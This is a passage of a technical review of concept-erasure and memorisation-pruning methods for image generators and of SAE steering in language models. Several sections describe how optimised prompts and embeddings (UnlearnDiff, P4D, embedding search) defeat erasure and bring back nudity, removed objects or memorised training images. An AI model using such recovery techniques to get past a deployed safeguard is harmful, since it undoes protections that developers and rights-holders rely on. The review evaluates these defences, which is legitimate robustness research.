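Damage limited to related concepts can still be serious for a user who wants one of them. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested removal on flower species and dog breeds, where every kept concept is closely related to the target. A classifier recognised only 49% to 62% of images of the remaining species or breeds after UCE removed one, and 10.2% after UCE removed ten dog breeds at once.

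Their own method, NLCE, first finds the target's neighbours. It searches a large pool of concepts, such as Wikipedia titles, for those closest to the target in meaning, discards abstract and obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity according to CLIP. It then multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$P_c=(I-\beta P_F)+\gamma P_{\mathcal N}P_F$$

where $P_F$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the target's directions and $P_{\mathcal N}$ the part along its neighbours' directions. The first bracket removes the target's part. The last term restores as much of the removed part as the neighbours share.

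In the two-dimensional example, with the spaniel as the only neighbour and $\beta=\gamma=1$, removing the springer's direction alone would turn the spaniel's vector from $(0.8,0.6)$ into $(0,0.6)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the original. Adding the last term gives $(0.51,0.98)$ and raises the similarity to 0.90. The springer's own vector becomes $(0.64,0.48)$, which points in the spaniel's original direction. In this simple case, NLCE replaces the target with its neighbour, an approach that the results of Bui and colleagues support.

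Two further stages work inside the image network. NLCE uses cross-attention to locate patches where traces of the target remain, weakens the link between those patches and the target's tokens, and sets the patches' activations to zero if the traces are strong enough. When NLCE removed a single flower or breed, the classifier recognised the target in at most 16% of its images and the other flowers or breeds in 76% to 84% of theirs.

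With ten dog breeds removed, the classifier recognised 91.9% of images of other breeds but also 26.8% of images of the targets. Other breeds were preserved better than when one target was removed, perhaps partly because NLCE looks for each target in the prompt, by comparing words and text vectors, and applies only the matching edits. A prompt for a breed that wasn't removed, such as a poodle, may therefore go unedited, so the higher score doesn't necessarily show that the edits do less harm to other breeds.

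### Sparse autoencoders on text vectors

A developer can use a sparse autoencoder to edit vectors inside the text encoder instead of changing the matrices that read the text vectors. Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers (2025) uses a TopK autoencoder to steer the vectors away from the target concept. According to He and colleagues, who propose a rival method, Concept Steerers uses every feature associated with the target. Those would include features that other concepts need. In an example from Tian and colleagues, "nudity" and "person" both contain information about the human body, so suppressing everything related to nudity could also affect pictures of clothed people.

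Tian and colleagues' method, Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), removes these shared features from the list. Their autoencoder reads vectors from the eighth block of the text encoder and has 524,288 features, of which 64 are active for each token. For a concept whose name has several tokens, each feature's score is its highest activation on any of them, and the highest-scoring features form the set $F_c$. The program does the same for a list $R$ of concepts to keep, then selects

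$$\hat F_c=F_c\setminus\bigcup_{r\in R}F_r$$

Suppose the target is Bill Clinton and the list of people to keep includes Bill Murray. If a feature for "Bill" is among the top features for both men, ItD leaves it alone and suppresses only features that none of the kept concepts share. To remove several people, it combines their feature sets without retraining the autoencoder.

ItD also uses the autoencoder to decide whether a prompt needs editing. The program suppresses the selected features, decodes the result and compares it with the original vector. A prompt without the target should hardly activate these features, so the two vectors should be similar. A large difference suggests that the target is present. Tian and colleagues print the inequality in the opposite direction, but they also report that stronger suppression improves the classification, which fits this reading. If the program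 finds no target, it passes on the original vector, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't affect the image.

ItD removed 50 celebrities at once. A face classifier recognised none of them afterwards, while its accuracy on 100 other celebrities was 89.12%, the same as for the unmodified model. With 100 artists removed, the average CLIP score for their styles fell from 29.72 to 19.88, and scores for other artists didn't change. For nudity, Tian and colleagues chose features using only the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18, the same as with SAeUron.

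The nudity result is good evidence for stability across wordings, because features chosen from four words also worked on thousands of users' prompts. The perfect preservation of other celebrities is weaker evidence for suppressibility. Their pictures showed no difference on a standard measure before and after removal, as one would expect if ItD classified their prompts as needing no edit. This shows that ItD can distinguish the names, but not that it can remove Bill Clinton from a prompt while preserving everything else in the picture.

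The autoencoder also had an advantage with names because its training data included 200 celebrities and 200 artists, among them those in the tests, and it had more than a thousand features for each name. SAeUron did much worse on styles missing from its autoencoder's training data, so ItD might also do worse on names missing from its own.

### Is one feature enough?

He and colleagues make the strongest claim for localisation in this group. Their method, SNCE, can remove nudity by using a single feature, which they call a neuron, out of 3,072. To find it, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". For each feature $i$, the program computes

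$$s_i=f_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bar z_{ij}$$

where $\bar z_{ij}$ is the feature's scaled activation at token position $j$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $f_i$ counts the positions where the feature is active. The score therefore favours features that are both frequently and strongly active. SNCE discards every feature that is ever active on the prompts without nudity and ranks the rest by their scores on the prompts with it. This is stricter than ConceptPrune's rule, which accepts any increase in activity.

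When a user asks for a picture, the program subtracts the selected features' directions from the prompt's vectors:

$$h'=h-\lambda\sum_{i\in R_c}z_i^{(c)}\,\mathbf d_i$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 0.8 for nudity, and $R_c$ contains the selected features.

| Features used | Exposed body parts on I2P | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 |
| 1 | 25 | 30.97 |
| 10 | 23 | 30.89 |
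| 20 | 17 | 30.87 |

Most of the effect comes from one feature. However, the activation $z_i^{(c)}$ in the formula comes from a list of words for the concept, such as "naked" and "topless", not from the user's prompt. As the formula stands, SNCE therefore shifts a prompt for a sandwich the same way as a prompt for a nude. The result shows that moving text vectors in one direction suppresses nudity, but not that the feature is active whenever a prompt would produce nudity.

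A developer might also be able to find that direction without the autoencoder. Each pair of prompts differs mainly in a word like "naked", so the developer could average the differences between the paired text vectors and subtract the result. If this worked equally well, the experiment would be evidence that nudity has a direction in text space, but not that the autoencoder has found the concept's natural unit. Another concern is that the training data included prompts from I2P, the benchmark that He and colleagues used for testing.

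Violence was harder to remove. On I2P's violent prompts, SNCE reduced the share of images that a detector flagged from 40.1% to 17.7%, while ESD reduced it to 16.7% and RECE to 14.2%. SNCE's words for this concept were "violence", "blood" and "bleeding", and the published examples of its prompt pairs all add or remove blood. The selected feature may therefore represent blood, and pictures can be violent without it. SAeUron had a similar problem with abstract concepts in the image network, so suppressing the concept in the text signal instead doesn't solve it. Even for nudity, optimised prompts from P4D still succeeded in 42.6% of cases.

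### GrOCE: deleting words from the prompt

GrOCE, by Han and colleagues, uses the geometry of text vectors to decide which tokens to delete from the prompt, then encodes the shortened prompt again. It doesn't edit vectors or matrices, and it works in three stages.

The first stage builds a graph whose nodes are tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary. It links two tokens if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold, and the link is stronger for more similar tokens. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises for tokens whose similarities to their neighbours vary more.

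The second stage finds a cluster of concepts around the target. The program considers only nodes within two links of the target and computes

$$s=e^{-\varphi L}\,Y$$

Here $Y$ is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and $L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links between these nodes. The calculation works like heat spreading from the target through the graph for a time $\varphi=3$. A node gets a high score if it has strong links to the target or many indirect routes to it. The target and the eight highest-scoring nodes form the cluster $\mathcal V_c$. Han and colleagues give "grizzly" and "panda" as examples from the cluster for "bear".

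The last stage compares each token in the prompt with the cluster. For token $t_i$ with text vector $f_i$, it computes

$$\alpha_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal V_c}e^{-\gamma\,d(t_i,j)}\,\langle f_i,x_j\rangle\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of concept $j$ and $d$ is the number of links between it and the token. The program deletes the token if the length of $\alpha_i$ exceeds 10. If the target is "elephant", the prompt "The elephant eats bananas" would become "The eats bananas".

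On prompts for Snoopy, GrOCE reduced the CLIP score from 28.63 to 16.92, compared with 20.14 for AdaVD, another method that needs no training. For Van Gogh's style, the score fell from 29.01 to 23.28, compared with 24.26 for AdaVD. Preparing to remove ten concepts took 1.73 seconds. FID against the original model's pictures was exactly 0 for characters and styles that GrOCE was meant to keep. The scores for Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were identical whether GrOCE removed only these two or SpongeBob as well.

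The FID scores of 0 show only that GrOCE's deletion rule left these prompts alone. If a prompt for Mickey contains no token that GrOCE deletes, the model receives the same prompt as before and, with the same seed, draws the same picture. The scores don't show whether the model still draws Mickey when a prompt asks for both characters and GrOCE deletes only Snoopy. The low CLIP scores for Snoopy are also unsurprising, since the image network never receives his name.

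The clustering stage does matter. Without it, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell further, to 14.51, but FID for other concepts rose to 426.74, presumably because the rule was deleting words from almost every prompt. The graph can also catch words that a simple list might miss. In examples from Han and colleagues, removing "monster" also suppresses mummies and zombies, and removing "violence" affects the prompt "Two men are fighting". They present this as an advantage, but it is one only if the developer wants to remove related concepts too. NLCE is designed to preserve such concepts.

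GrOCE doesn't depend on any activation in the image network, so a new seed or denoising schedule can't change which tokens it deletes. This avoids the part of the locality assumption that concerns sampling, but the rest still has to hold for text vectors. The concept has to be localised in a small cluster of tokens, every prompt that produces it has to contain a token close to that cluster, and deleting those tokens has to remove the concept without changing the rest of the picture.

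Han and colleagues object that UCE may fail when prompts are rephrased, but they don't report GrOCE's success rates on rephrased prompts. Their main tests insert names such as "Snoopy" into templates. A list of forbidden names would probably delete the same words and also score an FID of 0. Prompts that describe Snoopy without naming him, such as "Charlie Brown's beagle", would test the graph better.

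## Detecting a concept versus suppressing it: the patch replacement experiment

GrOCE deletes the words that name a concept, so it only has to recognise those words. SAeUron and SAEmnesia rely on two claims: that certain features are active where a cat is forming in the picture, and that scaling those features removes the cat. Unlearning accuracy tests both claims at once. If the cat still appears or the picture is badly distorted, the developer can't tell from the score whether the features marked the wrong places, or marked the right places but scaling them was a bad way to remove the cat.

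*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests the two claims separately. Three of the five researchers had also developed SAEmnesia, so the criticism applies to their own method.

### One set of features, two interventions

The experiment uses four pipelines, each with its own SAE. Three of them, SAeUron, SAEmnesia and guided SAEs, read activations from up.1.1 in UnlearnCanvas's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guided SAEs use labels during training to tie features to concepts. They were designed for language models, and Cassano and colleagues adapted them to image generation. The fourth pipeline runs on SDXL-Turbo and uses an SAE from *One-Step is Enough* (2024), a study of what that model's blocks compute.

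Each pipeline first removes objects by scaling. SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply the selected features by a negative number. For guided SAEs and SDXL-Turbo, the program instead shifts each patch that contains the concept by a fixed amount along the feature's direction.

In the second run, the features serve only as detectors. The program flags the patch at row $h$ and column $w$ if any of the concept's features is more active there than usual:

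$$M_{h,w}=1\iff \text{some } n\in\mathcal F_c \text{ has } Z_{h,w,n}>\mu(n,t,\mathcal D)$$

Here $\mathcal F_c$ is the set of features selected for concept $c$, $Z_{h,w,n}$ is the activation of feature $n$ at that patch, and $\mu(n,t,\mathcal D)$ is its average at step $t$ over pictures with and without the concept. The program then overwrites the activation vector of every flagged patch with the vector of a randomly chosen unflagged patch:

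$$\tilde{\mathbf X}_{h,w}=\begin{cases}\mathbf X_{h',w'} & \text{if } M_{h,w}=1\\ \mathbf X_{h,w} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Cassano and colleagues call this patch embedding replacement (PER). If the picture shows a horse in a field, the patches that were becoming the horse receive vectors that the network computed for the grass or the sky in the same picture at the same step. The SAE's reconstructions never enter the network, and the developer has no multiplier to tune. By default, the program also flags the patches next to each flagged one, because the network mixes information between neighbours. If it flags the whole picture, it fills the patches with random noise.

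### How far scaling moves the activations

To measure how unusual the scaled activations are, Cassano and colleagues generated one picture for each of the 20 objects with and without removal, and recorded the vectors at the patches where the SAE detected the object. They did this with the weakest, median and strongest multipliers in each pipeline's range. At the median multiplier, between a fifth and four fifths of the numbers in the vectors fell outside the range the model produces without intervention. The vectors' lengths changed even more. Most normal vectors have a length of around 100, while some scaled ones reached 1,000.

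| Pipeline | Numbers outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| Guided SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% |

A single feature can have such a large effect because SAeUron's formula can change its value so much. In the earlier cat example, a multiplier of −1 changed the feature's value from 4 to −10. The candidate multipliers for SAeUron and SAEmnesia run from −1 to −30. The middle candidate, −15, would change the feature's value to −150, which shifts the activation vector by more than the length of a typical activation vector.

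The median probably overstates the problem for SAEmnesia, whose multipliers average −6.60 in practice. The reversal may also not cause the whole shift. In the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, the SAE's output replaces the original vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error enters the network too. They don't report a control run with no feature changed. But reconstruction error can't be the main cause in the other two pipelines, which add a shift to the original vector instead of replacing it. Almost all of the vectors in those pipelines still ended up with abnormal lengths.

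### Counting the damaged pictures

Cassano and colleagues then had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, label pictures as good or bad. A picture was bad if it had a large blob that didn't match the surrounding style, if it was mostly one flat colour, or if it showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. Without any concept removal, the artifact rate, which is the share of bad pictures, was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL-Turbo.

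| Pipeline | Artifact rate with scaling | Artifact rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Guided SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | 61.0% | 8.0% |

SAeUron and SAEmnesia visibly damaged about half of the pictures from which they removed an object. UnlearnCanvas's accuracy scores don't show this. The damage was worse for nudity, where SAEmnesia with one feature had an artifact rate of 98%. Its low count of exposed body parts is less impressive if nearly every picture was damaged. Replacement reduced the artifact rate to 39.7% and the body part count from 47 to 27. With SAeUron, replacement raised the count slightly, from 18 to 21.

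The automatic judge could have favoured replacement. Its instructions describe the typical faults of scaling but allow pictures that are "abstract, noisy, or heavily stylized" if the style is consistent, so a picture with patches of grass scattered where a horse used to be could be rated as free of artifacts. Two studies with people make this bias an unlikely explanation for the improvement. In one, 18 people looked at 150 images and, by majority vote, found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, 10.0% of those made with replacement and none of those from the unmodified model. The automatic judge's rates for the same images were 39.5%, 14.0% and 10.0%, which understated the difference between SAEmnesia and replacement.

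In the other study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's pictures with the replacement versions in 47 pairs. They preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that weren't ties (95.5%), so it is clearly the better of the two interventions. But people rated both pictures as bad in 231 of the 256 ties, which is about a fifth of all judgements.

The improvement also varied by object. With SAeUron, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. If the 1,020 pictures were divided evenly among the 20 objects, the change for dogs is two pictures out of 51. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences in SAEmnesia's results to how well the SAE detects each object. That explanation is also plausible for dogs with SAeUron, which uses one feature for the heads of both dogs and cats in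 the early steps. However, the rate for cats fell from 88.2% to 27.5%, so the shared feature can't be the whole explanation.

Replacement still produces far more artifacts than the unmodified model. Each replacement vector is normal where it came from, but a sky vector in the middle of a lawn may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Cassano and colleagues compared the replacement vectors with all the vectors in the picture and found a much smaller shift than with scaling. That comparison ignores where the vectors are, so it can't detect an unusual arrangement.

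### Does replacement still remove the object?

Cleaner pictures would be worth little if the horses stayed in them. With three of the four pipelines, replacement removed objects about as well as scaling or better:

| Pipeline | Intervention | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Scaling | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% |
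| SAEmnesia | Scaling | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% |
| Guided SAE | Scaling | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% |
| Guided SAE | Replacement | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | Scaling | 13.92% | 85.55% | – |
| SDXL-Turbo SAE | Replacement | 14.41% | 86.06% | – |

The SAeUron baseline comes from a run by SAEmnesia's developers and is the weaker of the published results. Compared with Cywiński and Deja's final figures for SAeUron, replacement removes more objects but does more damage to other concepts.

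SAE reconstruction, much more than the multiplier, may explain why replacement preserves styles better. SAeUron and SAEmnesia pass every patch through the SAE, including patches without the target, and the reconstruction could blur their style. Replacement leaves unflagged patches unchanged. Scaling with a guided SAE also changes only flagged patches, and with that SAE, scaling and replacement preserve styles almost equally well. If reconstruction is the cause, a developer could keep SAeUron's multiplier and protect styles better by restoring the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

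On SDXL-Turbo, neither intervention removes the target. Unlearning accuracy is about 14%, but the classifier also fails to recognise about 14% of the objects that the model is supposed to keep, so the target is no harder to recognise than any other object. Replacement damages the pictures less, with artifacts falling from 61% to 8%, but leaves the target in them.

The choice of block may explain this failure. According to an analysis summarised in *Concept Acupuncturist*, the block that the pipeline uses, up.0.1, refines colour and style, while down.2.1 controls the overall composition. A feature in up.0.1 could respond reliably to a horse that earlier blocks have already put in the image, and overwriting that feature would be too late to remove the horse. *Concept Acupuncturist* removed most churches from the same model's images after choosing among four blocks, but it also retrained the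 chosen block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of block.

### Flagged patches are often too few

The results above depend on flagging neighbouring patches as well. Without this padding, replacement removes much less with the two pipelines whose SAEs are less strictly tied to labels:

| Pipeline | Flagged patches only | With adjacent patches | With patches up to two away |
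|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 49.12% | 85.37% | 88.82% |
| SAEmnesia | 77.84% | 91.37% | 93.92% |
| Guided SAE | 93.33% | 94.02% | 91.72% |

A padding of one turns a single flagged patch into a block of up to nine, if diagonal neighbours count, which is a large area on a 16 by 16 grid. The heatmaps for individual pictures look precise, but half of the objects remain when the program overwrites everything the heatmaps mark. So SAeUron's features detect the object, but the activations that produce it extend well beyond the patches where those features are active.

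A test with SAEmnesia supports this reading. When the program copied the nearest unflagged patch instead of a random one, unlearning accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.51%. The nearest patches probably still contained traces of the object, so copying them put those traces back.

Timing could also matter. With SAEmnesia and no padding, the program replaces few patches early in denoising and more towards the end. The masks are scattered at first and tighten around the object as it takes shape. By then the network may already have determined the object's outline. If so, padding would help by covering more of the picture in the early steps.

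The higher score for guided SAEs suggests that training with labels can make features mark an object more completely. These features could also just be active over a larger area, which would have the same effect as padding. Cassano and colleagues show the number of replaced patches only for SAEmnesia, so either explanation is possible. But the guided SAE preserved more than 95% of other objects and styles without padding, so it can't be flagging large parts of every picture.

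### Locality or the multiplier?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that features which detect a concept are not necessarily suitable for controlling it. The comparison with SAEmnesia supports this well, since both runs use the same features and achieve similar removal, but the artifact rate with replacement is less than a third as high. The experiment supports the locality assumption's claim that a few features can locate an object, at least roughly, but contradicts its claim that scaling those features can remove the object cleanly.

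The damage depends largely on the size of the multiplier. SAeUron does little harm with the mild multiplier it uses for styles, but objects need much stronger ones. Cassano and colleagues show the same horse prompt with increasingly strong multipliers. Weak ones leave the horse in the picture, and strong ones ruin the image. *Concept Acupuncturist* describes the same trade-off on SDXL-Turbo. Its training targets come from negatively scaled features, so they may also lie outside the normal range.

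A smaller multiplier alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the large one compensates for incomplete localisation. SAeUron reverses features at the same patches that replacement overwrites without padding, since both use the same threshold. Reversal removes 87.16% of objects, while overwriting removes 49.12%. Overwriting leaves none of the object's own activation at those patches in that block, so the surviving objects must come from other patches or other blocks, and reversal must be suppressing those contributions too. It can do this because later layers mix information between patches, so an extremely long vector at one patch also disturbs its neighbours. Padding overwrites the neighbours directly and does less damage.

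SAeUron's main problem is poor locality, and its multiplier compensates for this but damages the image. With guided SAEs, the problem is the multiplier. Overwriting their flagged patches achieves 93.33% removal, but shifting the same patches along the feature's direction achieves only 78.14% and damages more images. On SDXL-Turbo, a gentler intervention at the same patches is no more effective, which suggests that the problem there is the location, probably the choice of block.

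Replacement also tests a weaker kind of locality than SAeUron requires. SAeUron changes only the cat's features, whereas replacement discards the entire vector, including information about lighting and texture. Replacement's success shows that objects occupy limited areas of a picture, as expected, and that SAE features can locate most of those areas. It doesn't show that the cat can be separated from the rest of the activation at the same patch.

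For the same reason, replacement is unlikely to work for Van Gogh's style. His brushwork covers the whole canvas, so the picture would have few or no clean patches to copy. Cassano and colleagues tested only objects and nudity.

A third intervention would help separate the effects of scaling from those of the feature's direction. The program could set each selected feature to the value it has in unflagged patches and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the pictures were clean and the object gone, the features would be suitable controls after all, and only the negative values would be the problem. ActErase does something similar with neurons, with good results in removing nudity. Nobody has reported this test for the four SAE pipelines.

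### Optimised inputs defeat both interventions

Optimised inputs from UnlearnDiff reduce unlearning accuracy sharply with either intervention. Cassano and colleagues tested them on objects with SAeUron and SAEmnesia:

| Pipeline | Intervention | Unlearning accuracy before | Unlearning accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Scaling | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
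| SAEmnesia | Scaling | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |

Cywiński and Deja claimed that SAeUron is highly robust because it filters the model's internal activations, and they reported only a minimal drop with the same search program. The new figures contradict this for objects. Cassano and colleagues count replacement as an improvement for SAEmnesia because accuracy falls by 34.9 points instead of 40.1. But accuracy with replacement starts lower and ends slightly lower, so a user who tries such inputs would succeed about as often.

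Since both interventions fail to a similar degree, the multiplier is probably not the cause of this weakness. Both use the same detector and act on the same block. Either the selected features stay inactive when the object returns, which would be a failure of stability, or they flag the right patches and other blocks generate the object anyway. Counting the flagged patches in these images would help distinguish these explanations, and the same code already produces such counts for ordinary prompts.

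### The same gap in language models

Researchers had already found a gap between detection and control in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Each answer's score, from 0 to 2, combined a language model's ratings of its use of the concept, its adherence to the user's instruction and its fluency. SAE features scored 0.165 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. For every method that adds a direction to the activations, a stronger intervention made the model follow instructions less well.

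In AxBench, choosing SAE features that detect concepts better did not improve steering. The original features distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it only moderately well, scoring 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better features, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. This resembles the result in image generators, although AxBench adds concepts instead of removing them and so doesn't require negative feature values.

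Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. They matched features to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept only the best matches, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. For several groups of topics, SAE steering then scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. It still scored lower than prompting. Prompting also scored higher than before, so the new concepts were probably easier, which would make SAEs look better than they should when compared with the old LoRA score.

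Jørgensen and Hansen's result weakens a general claim that features which detect a concept are poor at controlling it. They normally also filtered features by a measure of their effect on the model's output, but dropping this filter made little difference. Features chosen only for matching a topic mostly steered the model towards it. Even so, they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

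## One image, many activation patterns: the memorised-image experiments

Cassano and colleagues left open whether optimised inputs restore removed objects by keeping SAeUron's features inactive or by using another part of the network. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on single training images rather than concepts. Diffusion models sometimes memorise a training image and reproduce it almost exactly from its caption, whatever the seed. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an image has a fixed activation pattern that a developer can switch off.

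A memorised photograph of a car is a much narrower target than the concept of a car. A developer who removes the photograph wants the model to keep drawing cars, including similar ones, so the results don't automatically apply to concept removal. But the narrow target makes it easier to measure how stable the activation patterns are. When a model draws two different cars, its activations may differ only because the cars do. That explanation is unlikely when the model reproduces the same photograph twice.

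Models mostly memorise images that appear many times in their training data. Researchers know of 500 captions that trigger memorised content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model copies the whole image for 112 of them and only part of it for the other 388, such as the shape of a phone case whose pattern varies. The main results concern the 112 full copies.

### Two pruning methods that seemed to work

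Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the responsible neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention. Their method, NeMo, searches seven of these layers, in the first half and the middle of the U-Net. For each neuron $i$ and caption $y$, it computes

$$z_i(y)=\frac{a_i(y)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $a_i(y)$ is the neuron's average absolute activation over the caption's tokens, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over ordinary captions. NeMo first switches off every neuron more than five standard deviations from its mean. If the model still copies the image, NeMo lowers this threshold and adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the copying stops. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then individually, and leaves off only those whose return would restart the copying.

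The results seemed to strongly support the locality assumption. With NeMo, switching off a median of four neurons stopped the model from producing a full copy, and one neuron was enough for 28 captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues compared the model's pictures with the training images using a copy-detection score, which is 1 for identical images. Switching off the neurons NeMo found lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. General image quality barely changed even with 750 neurons switched off. Reversing the neurons with a negative multiplier worked no better than setting them to zero.

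Hintersdorf and colleagues write that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. They also suggest adapting NeMo to find neurons for concepts such as violence and nudity.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), a team that included all three developers of ConceptPrune, introduced the second method in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*. They applied ConceptPrune's Wanda-based selection rule to the same feed-forward weights, with a cutoff of 1%, but compared memorised captions with an empty prompt.

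Chavhan and colleagues repeated the selection with ten sets of ten captions. The selected weights overlapped heavily, and deleting the weights found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside that set. They concluded that memorisation occupies a small subspace that many images share. They also fine-tuned the model on data in which 100 images each appeared 50 times. An extraction program recovered eight of these images before pruning and none afterwards.

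Some of the overlap may come from weights that have little to do with memorisation. The comparison uses an empty prompt, so weights that respond to any ordinary caption could also pass it.

### The images come back

Kowalczuk and colleagues, who include all five developers of NeMo, applied both methods and then searched automatically for inputs that would bring the images back. Each input is a text embedding, the complete list of vectors that the U-Net receives in place of a prompt, and it doesn't have to correspond to any words. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten seeds gave a picture with a copy-detection score above 0.7.

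| Model | Pruning method | Reproducible from captions | Reproducible from optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The figures for version 2.0 come from only 32 images, because its developers trained it on data with fewer duplicates.

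The pruned neurons and weights can't contribute to a new copy, so the model must have reproduced the image using others. The suppressibility claim is therefore false for these sets. The model needed them to copy the image from its caption, but could still copy it from another input without them.

Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the procedure, running NeMo on the new embeddings, pruning the neurons it found and searching for embeddings again. After five rounds, the model could still reproduce 99% of the images. In some cases, NeMo found no more neurons to prune even though the embeddings still produced the image.

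Wanda could stop the copying if it deleted enough weights, but the damage grew with the share deleted:

| Feed-forward weights deleted | Reproducible from optimised embeddings | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

In this table, no small set of weights accounts for most of the copying. At 10%, the model also drew noticeably worse pictures from paraphrases of the memorised captions. It may have stopped copying the photographs partly because it had become worse at drawing what was in them.

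### Could the search force any image?

A text embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that the U-Net produces contains 16,384. With so many numbers to adjust, a long enough search might find an embedding that makes the model draw a picture it had never memorised. In that case, a successful search would not show whether the picture remained in the weights.

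Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a search of 1,000 steps reproduced all 100 of the ordinary photographs they tried, so they limited the search to 50 steps in the main experiments. Within this limit, at most 2% of non-memorised images could be reproduced, compared with 72% and 99% of the memorised images after pruning. Ordinary photographs generally needed about 500 steps, and even images the model had generated itself needed about 200.

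Because of this control, the recovery is good evidence that the pruned models still contain specific information about the memorised images. The difference is one of degree, however, since 25% of the non-memorised images were also reproducible with 150 steps. Memorised images were harder to recover after pruning with Wanda than with NeMo (18% versus 79% were reproducible after ten steps), so the feed-forward weights that Wanda deletes probably do contribute to the copying.

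### Where the triggers are

The recovery shows that pruning failed, but not whether different inputs reproduce an image through the same internal pattern. To study this, Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for 100 embeddings that all trigger one memorised image, starting each search at a different random point. Every search succeeded.

The triggers were scattered across the embedding space. They stayed close to their starting points and ended up further apart than those points were. Searches that began at the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions gave the same result. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that an image's triggers have no particular location.

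However, distances in such a large space can hide a component that the triggers share. Two random starting points are typically about $\sqrt{2\times 59{,}136}\approx 344$ units apart. If every search had added the same 20-unit shift, the triggers would be exactly as scattered as their starting points, even though that one shift made them all work. The real triggers moved further apart, so their shifts were not identical, but the shifts could still have a component in common. Comparing the directions of the shifts would test this better than comparing the positions of the triggers.

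### How much the activations differ

For the second measurement, Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the activations that the triggers produce. They define the discrepancy between embeddings $y_i$ and $y_j$ in a given layer as

$$D(y_i,y_j)=\lVert A(y_i)-A(y_j)\rVert_2^2$$

where $A(y)$ lists the layer's activations at the first denoising step. They used the same starting noise throughout and averaged $D$ over all pairs of embeddings. If one image had one activation pattern, the average for its 100 triggers should be much lower than the average for the captions of 100 different memorised images.

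In the value layers that NeMo searches, activations for one image's triggers differed on average about as much as activations for captions of different images. In Wanda's feed-forward layers, the triggers differed slightly less than the captions, but still considerably. The NeMo result adds little to the first measurement, because a value layer multiplies the text vectors by a matrix and receives nothing from the picture. Scattered embeddings will therefore usually produce scattered activations there, whatever image the model generates.

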